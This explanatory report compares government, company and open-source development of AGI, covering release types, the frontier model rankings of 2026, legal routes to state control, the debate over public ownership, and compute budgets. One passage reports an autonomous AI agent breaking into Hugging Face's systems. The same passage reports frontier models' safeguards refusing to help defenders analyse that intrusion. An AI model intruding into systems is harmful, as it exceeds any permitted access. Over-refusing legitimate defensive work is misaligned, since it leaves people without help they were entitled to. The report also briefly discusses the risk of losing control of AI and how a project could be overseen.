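# Should AGI be developed by national governments, for-profit companies, or open-source communities?

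## What are the three options, and who develops the most capable AI today?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and the debate over who should do so centres on three options. A national government could run the project itself, as governments have run weapons and space programmes. For-profit companies could keep competing to build it, under whatever rules states impose. Or open-source communities, meaning volunteers, non-profits and universities that work in public, could build AGI and let anyone download it.

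The three options overlap more than their names suggest, which causes a lot of confusion in the debate. Clearing it up requires a few terms, and AGI is the most contested of them.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability instead of labour. An AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. They scored models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, using tests adapted from ones designed for people. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5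 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised professional know-how and say their score does not directly predict automation, so a model that scores 100% might still do a tax lawyer's job badly. And a model that forgets everything between sessions might outperform people at most paid work if its users saved its notes.

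The definition of AGI matters for the choice of developer because promises and powers depend on it. In the same Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI wrote both this promise and the definition of AGI that determines when it applies. A law that let a government step in once a company "reached AGI" would have the same weakness, because it would depend on what counts as AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The company also published new principles that year that emphasize AGI less than the Charter did, according to heise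 online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against five families of definitions and found that it held only under definitions based on task performance. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may well be out of date. The paper's underlying argument has held up better. It argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when investors, regulators and governments react.

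In this report, AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. This is a stricter standard than either definition because it covers more than OpenAI's "most" work and requires specialised skills that a well-educated adult may lack.

### Weights, compute and kinds of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, and there is no agreed cutoff.

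A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that drive its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Training and running a model both require computing power, called compute. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that developers train modern models on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, for weeks or months. Serving a large model to many users then occupies chips for as long as the service lasts, so a free download is of little use to somebody who cannot pay for the hardware.

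Developers release their models in three main ways:

- With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service.
- With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights.
- With an open-source model, the developer also publishes the code and enough about the training data for others to study the model and rebuild it.

In everyday speech "open source" often covers any model that people can download, even if its developer has released only the weights. Researchers who have only the weights can observe what a model does, but Tan and colleagues point out that they cannot verify the developer's safety claims or fully explain the model's behaviour without the data and training methods. Full publication is rare. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for a complete data recipe,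 but Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that none of the 16 notable releases it examined came with one. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that finding and adds that the French company Mistral attaches commercial restrictions to the licence of one of its open-weight models.

### Ownership and openness are separate questions

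"Government" and "company" describe who owns and controls a project, while "open" describes what the developer releases, and to whom. These can vary independently, so the three options don't fit on a single scale from the tightest control to the loosest. For example, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by experts from companies, universities and civil society, describes a hypothetical closed model from a transparently governed non-governmental organisation that gives free support to users in poor countries. Four real models show how ownership and openness combine.

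| Model | Who controls the project | What outsiders can get | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, a US company | Use of the model through online services | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company | The weights | Open-weight |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, a US non-profit | Weights, training data, code and intermediate versions | Open-source |
| Apertus | A Swiss public consortium | Weights, training data and training code | Open-source |

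Olmo (also written OLMo) is the clearest case of an open-source model from a non-profit. With *Olmo 3*, in November 2025, the research institute Ai2 published every stage from the training data to the finished model, so users can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the data behind it. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers, is open in the same way but funded differently, so a change of government could directly end the Apertus programme but not Olmo.

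A single owner can also release models in different ways. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, lets people download models from its Qwen 3.8 series but offers the larger Qwen 4 only as a service, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports. Tan and colleagues note that Meta and others could stop releasing models openly, or tighten future licences, at any time. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

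No known frontier model is both closed and state-owned, though people who propose nationalising AGI development usually have this combination in mind. The open-community option combines control by volunteers or non-profits with public release. The record of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore evidence about the effects of open release, but it is little evidence about whether a community could build AGI.

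### Who builds what in late 2026

Companies build every known frontier model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one index. On 27 October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. A month later, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware.

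Other tests rank different companies first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it weak at software engineering. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google took the top three places in the last week of November and shared the top ten with Meta and Anthropic, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena measures which answers users prefer, which is not quite the same as ability. Still, a company leads on all three tests. The newest flagship models are also closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight launches that month by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and outsiders can download none of them.

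Companies dominate open-weight AI too, and most of the leading models are Chinese. In the June ranking in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), the top four models all came from Chinese firms, namely Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In the October index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 46 points, and the company has since released the weights, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The next best, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Open-weight models therefore trail the frontier by some months on general measures, but not on every task. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the index's nine tests, a set of tasks done in a computer's command line.

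Usage follows a similar pattern. Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones made up 36.5%, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The institute is a think tank that wants American companies to release more weights, so it has a reason to stress the Chinese lead, but the figures come from Hugging Face. The American challengers are also companies. Nvidia, the chip maker, publishes its own open models and has invested in several start-ups that do the same, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

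Volunteers and non-profits were once much closer to building the most capable AI. Tan and colleagues write that community projects such as OpenCLIP, which links images with text, matched or beat similar models from closed laboratories when they came out. Then the cost of training rose. When Ai2 improved its 32-billion-parameter Olmo model in late 2025 (parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights), the extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs, a small number compared with the thousands that Tan and colleagues describe. The language models that Ai2 released in November 2026 have at most 2.7 billion parameters, because they are meant to help researchers study how models learn. The largest fully open system in this group comes from IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, which published a 375-billion-parameter model with its data and code in September, according to CNA's *Abu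 Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The launch is part of the United Arab Emirates' push to become an AI hub, so it doesn't fit well with the idea of open source as a community of volunteers.

States mostly act as customers and funders of AI rather than as developers. The Manhattan Institute lists governments with privacy concerns among those who build on open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Much of the best-known community work ran on public supercomputers in France, Germany, Italy and the United States. Tan and colleagues argue for more such support, but concede that European countries spread their resources over so many national-language models that no single effort had enough compute to reach the frontier.

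States also regulate AI companies. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing power to Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware links those rules to a reported delay at Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models. Chinese law obliges developers to cooperate with state intelligence, and the Manhattan Institute attributes part of their success to subsidies. A developer that is a company on paper may be partly under state control in practice, so ownership, like openness, is a matter of degree.

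### Four tests, and why they pull against each other

Four tests allow a comparison of the options.

- Speed is how soon a kind of developer could build AGI, given the money, compute and talent that it can gather.
- Safety is whether the system does what its developers intend and how hard it is for people to use it for serious harm.
- Security is how well the developer can keep the weights and the methods behind them from thieves, foreign states included.
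- Accountability is whether people outside the project can find out what the developer is doing and make it change course.

No developer can maximise all four at once. OpenAI's 2018 Charter described two of the conflicts. It warned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, which would put speed ahead of safety. It also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less of its research. Such secrecy may prevent theft, but it weakens accountability by leaving outsiders less to check.

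Bateman and colleagues observe that openly released weights help independent researchers find and fix a model's flaws, but also let bad actors remove its safeguards through fine-tuning. How these effects balance has long been disputed. Security against theft is relevant only before release, because the weights are public afterward.

A model's safeguards can hurt the people they should protect. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and investigators later traced the attack to agents from OpenAI. When Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the intrusion, the safeguards blocked the requests, because questions about an attack look much the same whether they come from the attacker or the victim. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. This is a single case, which the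 Manhattan Institute cites in support of open weights, but any filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders.

Closed developers address this by vetting their customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to organisations that pass its checks. Vetting gives some defenders the tools they need without making those tools available to everyone, but it also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender.

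## What would a government AGI project look like, and how could a state create one?

No state is known to own a frontier model, so a government that wants to direct AGI development must either gain control over the companies already doing the work or start its own laboratory. Its control over a company can be partial, and the extent depends mainly on who owns the weights, who employs the researchers, and who decides whether to release a model.

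### The forms of state control

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the researchers | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation with state customers | The company | The company | The company, within the law |
| Minority shareholding | The company | The company | The company, unless the state's shares carry a veto |
| Soft nationalisation | The company | The company | The company on paper, officials to a growing extent |
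| Public-private partnership | Whoever the contract names | Mostly the companies | A joint board, or the state |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state, or a company it owns | The state |
| New state laboratory | The state | The state, or a contractor | The state |

In the loosest form, the government sets rules for all developers and buys AI services as other customers do. A large customer can press for better terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, but the company can refuse and lose the contract.

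A state could take a minority stake in an AI developer. The US government now often takes such stakes in companies. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted federal stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel, where the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10%. A 10% shareholder cannot normally order a company to release a product or hold one back, but a government can also hold special rights. In US Steel, which the Japanese company Nippon Steel owns, the government has a "golden share" that lets it veto some corporate decisions. If a golden share in an AI developer covered model releases, it would give the state more control over AGI than a much larger block of ordinary shares.

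Soft nationalisation means growing state control through contracts, rules, shares or embedded officials, without a full takeover. It is hard to detect from outside because the formal owner stays the same. The Intel deal shows how it can work. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers made public through a shareholder lawsuit. In them, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation, and the finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences". The government had leverage because Intel was due grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories. Congress had not meant companies to give up shares in return for those grants. The full notes of the board's meetings remain under seal, so the public record is incomplete.

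A government can apply this kind of pressure to a company without owning a stake in it. In November 2026, the chip maker Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. CBS News describes the White House's role in his return as instrumental, and the government held no stake in Nvidia at the time.

In a public-private partnership, the state and the companies pool compute, money and staff under a contract. Large weapons programmes work this way, with a contractor's engineers building to the state's specification. The contract determines who owns the model weights. It might give the state the strongest model and let the companies sell weaker versions, or it might leave all the weights with the companies and give the state only a right to use them.

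Under full nationalisation, the state takes over the companies, including their model weights, data centres and staff contracts. It could then own two laboratories and let them compete, or merge the companies into a centralised project, meaning a single AGI effort that absorbs or replaces a country's competing developers.

A new state laboratory would give the government complete control over its own project, but it would have to find researchers and compute that the companies already have. The state might not employ the scientists itself. At most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, the government owns the site and a contractor employs them. Private rivals could also continue their work unless the government restricted them, so one of them could still build AGI first.

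### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Project" he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and thinks superintelligence would be decisive in a war. He concludes that no start-up should be in charge of it. He argues that a private company cannot protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence services, and that such power is safer under a state's chain of command, courts and elected leaders than under a chief executive. He thinks officials could have the final say without seizing the companies outright. The laboratories could agree more or less voluntarily to a public-private partnership,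 similar to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing.

In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress to fund the programme largely through multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, although the comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project suggests a secret state laboratory. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies. The chemical firm DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors at Hanford that produced the project's plutonium.

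Both proposals rest on the premise that the US must reach AGI before China does. The security argument doesn't need that premise, but it supports government protection of AI companies rather than a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights unless the government helps them. The government could provide guards, intelligence and vetted staff at a private data centre without owning it.

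Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised US AGI project should work, without taking a position on whether the US should create one. Her design, which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, gives the main decisions to a board of technical experts. The board would decide whether the project could train a new model or expand what an AI system may do inside it. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever the effective compute behind a model had grown by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Both junior staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

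For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The comparison is imperfect because CRITIC carries reports about foreign threats, which officials have every reason to pass on, while an engineer in an AGI project might have to report that her own team's model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a protected channel for dissent and stronger whistleblower protection for such cases.

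The board's power to bind the project would come from Congress. A president who created the project by executive action alone could appoint a similar board, but could also overrule or dismiss it. How the project is legally created therefore affects who decides on release.

Some of the people most worried about AGI oppose a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a "light-touch" world, in which companies continue much as they do now, with a scenario partly based on Aschenbrenner's, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then to control its development worldwide. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. In their view, a national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people get access to dangerous models, but raises the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium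 to high. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of China building advanced AI first outweighs the danger of racing, while Barnett and Scher think the race itself is unacceptably dangerous.

### Legal routes in the United States

The route people mention most often is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president control how suppliers distribute materials, services and facilities needed for the effort. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that a government could combine these powers by ordering AI companies to work for the national project, then directing the available compute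 to it. Other developers would then lack the chips to train frontier models, even if the government didn't ban them or buy them.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had given him no such power. A president would have a much stronger legal case for using the Act to place urgent orders than for using it to take over a company's management. Even if a company were ordered to accept a contract, its researchers could still resign.

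A second route is to control chips and licences. The US already requires licences to export advanced AI chips. Under a January 2026 rule, it approves certain chip sales to China only if the government receives a share of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts at about 15–20%. Export licences give the government leverage over chipmakers with foreign customers, but they don't let it stop an American laboratory from buying chips at home. To do that, it would need the Defense Production Act's powers over distribution or a new law requiring licences for large training runs.

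The government could also buy the companies. In June 2026 private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Buying both at those valuations would have cost at least $1.75 trillion. By February, the government had committed only about $10 billion to all its company stakes, most of it to Intel. Congress would have to provide the money, and the researchers could still leave after the sale.

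Small stakes are cheaper, and the Trump administration has acquired its portfolio without congressional approval, according to Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato who spoke to CBS News. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress authorised the programme through which the government supported hundreds of banks. The administration could use Intel's CHIPS Act grants as leverage, but the act pays for chip factories, so with an AI laboratory it would need other leverage, such as defence contracts or permits for data centres. Trump also told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, including whether it might expose the government to charges of insider trading.

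New legislation would be the most secure basis for a state project. Congress could create and fund a laboratory, give its board binding powers and restrict private competitors. The main constraint is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Legislation is also slow and needs political agreement. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but Trump can veto what they pass. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the government's existing stakes, which suggests that it is more interested in limiting the president's dealings with companies than in giving him an AGI project.

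### The 2026 debate over public ownership

Most American politicians who discussed public ownership of AI in 2026 wanted the public to share in the companies' profits, and fewer asked who should control the technology.

As early as the beginning of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the government shares in the company, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Alaska has long shared its oil revenue with residents in a similar way.

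Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June, when he told journalists aboard Air Force One about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He said he would probably meet all the big developers the following week. NOTUS found that the companies had not known about this, and that Anthropic had not yet discussed handing over shares.

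The 5% figure emerged a month later. On 2 July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give that share of their equity to US sovereign funds. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.5 billion at its June valuation. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

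In an interview with TIME (2026) on 28 September, Trump said that he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories, but that the government might take shares in them. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that when the interviewers asked why the government had not done so, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that". He also claimed that the Intel stake had earned the government about $60 billion, and warned that regulation can put companies out of business. On this view, the state could profit from AI developers while leaving decisions about training and release to them.

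Senator Bernie Sanders wants the state to have a say in those decisions as well. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the largest AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies* reports that the government would receive voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block decisions. With half the seats, the government could stop a release but not order one. In the table, the plan falls between a minority shareholding and full nationalisation, and the companies would keep their weights and staff.

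The bill's weakest legal point may be that it calls the transfer a tax. The companies would very likely ask the courts to treat it as a taking of property, for which the government must pay. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, implies that, if the fund started at $7 trillion, the companies covered would be worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, were together worth about a fifth of that in June, so the bill would have to cover larger technology groups as well as specialised laboratories.

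A public stake also gives the state a financial reason to want the companies to grow. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). DeHaven objects that a referee should not own part of a team. The conflict of interest would be stronger under Sanders's plan than under OpenAI's, because Sanders wants the fund to support health care, education and housing. Officials who could block a dangerous model would know that doing so might reduce the money for hospitals and schools.

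Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued that legal liability could lead AI companies to seek nationalisation. In a September CNBC interview reported in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he said that people who build something able to destroy a tenth of the world are liable for it. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its risks, and Karp doubted that one with unlimited liability could do so. He said its only way out would be to ask the government to nationalise it. He said he believes AI companies privately want this, but was unsure what the government would do. He also predicted that a company's value would collapse when it offered the state half its shares, and again when officials joined the board.

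Karp's argument shows why owners might one day want a takeover, but it omits a cheaper remedy, which is for a legislature to limit their liability without owning the companies. Congress did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what plant operators must pay after an accident. AI companies may not deserve such protection, since a cap would weaken their reason to be careful.

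The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalise AI companies whether or not their owners agreed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. After some readers took the column for a plea to bail the companies out, Ackerman (2026) replied on 2 November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He acknowledges that he had not known how much France paid when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. His plan has the weakest legal basis of any in this debate, because the Act allows the government to place orders and direct supplies, which is far short of taking ownership, and the Fifth Amendment bars it from taking property without compensation.

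Opposition also came from inside the administration. On 16 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "I hope not" when an interviewer asked whether the government should own part of the big AI companies, according to BOL News. He preferred to let companies develop products and to enforce existing laws when those products cause harm. Twelve days later, Trump said he might take stakes, so the administration did not have a settled position. Michael's approach also has Karp's problem, because if courts held AI companies fully responsible for a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the companies own, and the state might have to step in anyway.

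Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects state ownership in every form. His June 2026 paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, treats equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation and outright ownership as "hard". He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work, and that an industry finds out through competition. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and approaches to support, and the rest would decline. He prefers to deal with the risks and share the gains through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

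Thierer's objection is strong against a centralised project, which would replace many competing bets with one, but weaker against OpenAI's plan. A fund that held 5% of each leading company would have no obvious reason to favour one over another, and the companies would still decide what to build. But a small stake offers little protection if officials can apply pressure in other ways, as the Intel papers suggest, and smaller developers outside the fund might have to compete against companies that the government partly owns.

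### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025, is the federal programme that people most easily mistake for a state AGI project. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes it as an effort to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the department's national laboratories. AI agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret results and choose next steps, with much of the cycle running automatically. The fields include energy, materials, biotechnology and nuclear security, and the stated goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years.

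The mission's purpose is to apply AI to research, and it could succeed by producing more scientific results without anyone building a system that does nearly all intellectual work. It also doesn't take over the companies' weights or researchers, or give officials any power over what the companies release. People understandably confuse it with a government AGI project. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of its main architects, has compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Jeannot considers it primarily a geopolitical decision, not a scientific one, because it explicitly aims to preserve US technological leadership as competition grows, particularly with China.

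The mission does give the government some of what a state laboratory would need, including supercomputers, scientists and experience running AI agents at secure sites. To turn it into an AGI project, the government would have to make general intelligence the goal and assemble enough compute and specialised staff to train frontier models. It would have to compete with the companies for both, or take them by one of the legal routes.

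## Which kind of developer would reach AGI fastest?

If governments changed nothing, a company would probably build AGI first, because companies own most of the chips, pay the highest salaries and decide quickly. The US government could in theory overtake any single company by pooling all the companies' chips. Open-source communities have far too little compute to lead, although companies that publish their models' weights are close behind the leading developers.

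These comparisons indicate who could train the largest models and run the most experiments, which has so far been a fairly good guide to who builds the best models. They don't predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much compute it requires.

### What companies spend

Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend more on AI data centres than anyone else. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* puts their capital spending in 2025 at $410 billion. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish financial site hisse.net, puts their spending by the end of September 2026 at $496.7 billion.

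Only part of this money goes towards developing AI models. The total includes buildings, power supplies and cooling, and the companies rent many of their chips to cloud customers. Meta also uses its data centres to run its social networks. Some of the spending also supports OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the four but rent much of their compute from large cloud companies.

The companies may not be able to keep investing at this rate. Their operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, barely more than they invested. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street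 trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would take in. Lenders and shareholders would have to cover the difference, and Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its latest results. A government that can tax and borrow is less vulnerable to a single quarter of poor results.

Companies' share of the world's AI compute has also grown. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the private sector's share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The two sectors jointly owned the rest. The true private share may be higher, because companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do. Governments can still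 use more capacity than they own by renting private supercomputers through cloud services.

### A state project in figures

People who want a government AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, and NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% during Apollo. In an economy of about $30.5 trillion, those shares come to $122 billion and $244 billion.

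The $725 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of the same GDP, six times the scaled-up Manhattan figure and three times the Apollo one. Even if the companies put only a third of it into developing AI models, together they would match Apollo. But a state project with an Apollo-sized budget would have more money than any one of them, since Amazon, the largest spender, planned about $220 billion for the year. A project on the Manhattan scale would have less than Meta, which planned about $150 billion.

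In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US national project with such a budget could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the individual calculations that chips perform. The run would use about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model when they wrote.

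They reached this figure in two ways. The first was to estimate how much computing power the project could buy. They assumed that it would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and that chips would give 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If the chips then trained one model for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, the training run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

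Berg and Ho's second method was to count the hardware the project could take over. They estimated the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that companies would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, this hardware would have the computing power of roughly 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the state used all of it for 100 days, the run would total about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

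The two results are close because an Apollo-sized budget is about what companies were already going to spend on chips. Most of the speedup would therefore come from using everyone's chips to train one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring it forward by about a year.

A shortage of electricity would probably not stop the project. Berg and Ho estimate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first.

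The estimate has several weaknesses, some of which Berg and Ho point out themselves:

- They take money and political support for granted. They also leave out the higher prices that such large orders would cause.
- The likeliest trigger for a national project might be a war over Taiwan, which would cut off much of the supply of chips.
- Some steps have to happen in order. Engineers test a very large run on smaller ones first, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.
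- The chips in the pool also run AI services for paying customers. If the state took all of them for 100 days, it would interrupt those services and the revenue that helps to pay for new chips.

The date is also no longer achievable. Berg and Ho, writing in July 2025, assumed about three years of chip purchases, and no such project has started. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that around 2026 or 2027 Washington would be preoccupied with the question of an AGI Manhattan Project. A project that began then could take over existing chips quickly, but it would have little time to buy more before 2028.

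The estimate applies only to the United States. Chinese developers have much less compute, and US export controls make it hard for them to buy the best chips, so a Chinese state project would have less compute to use. It might still gain a lot from combining what China has, which is also spread across competing companies.

### Staff, speed of decision and competing ideas

A government would struggle to match what companies pay. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), while the main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. A project could avoid that limit by hiring through a contractor, as most of the Energy Department's laboratories do. Secrecy would be harder to work around, because the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. A classified project might lose some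 of the people it most needed, including Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions, the vast majority of whom stay there.

Companies also build faster. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would usually be very impressive. The US Energy Department announced its Frontier supercomputer in May 2019, and the machine reached its target speed three years later. The comparison is a little unfair, since Frontier used new kinds of chips and was the first machine of its class. But public procurement rules would also slow a government AGI project, unless Congress or the president waived them.

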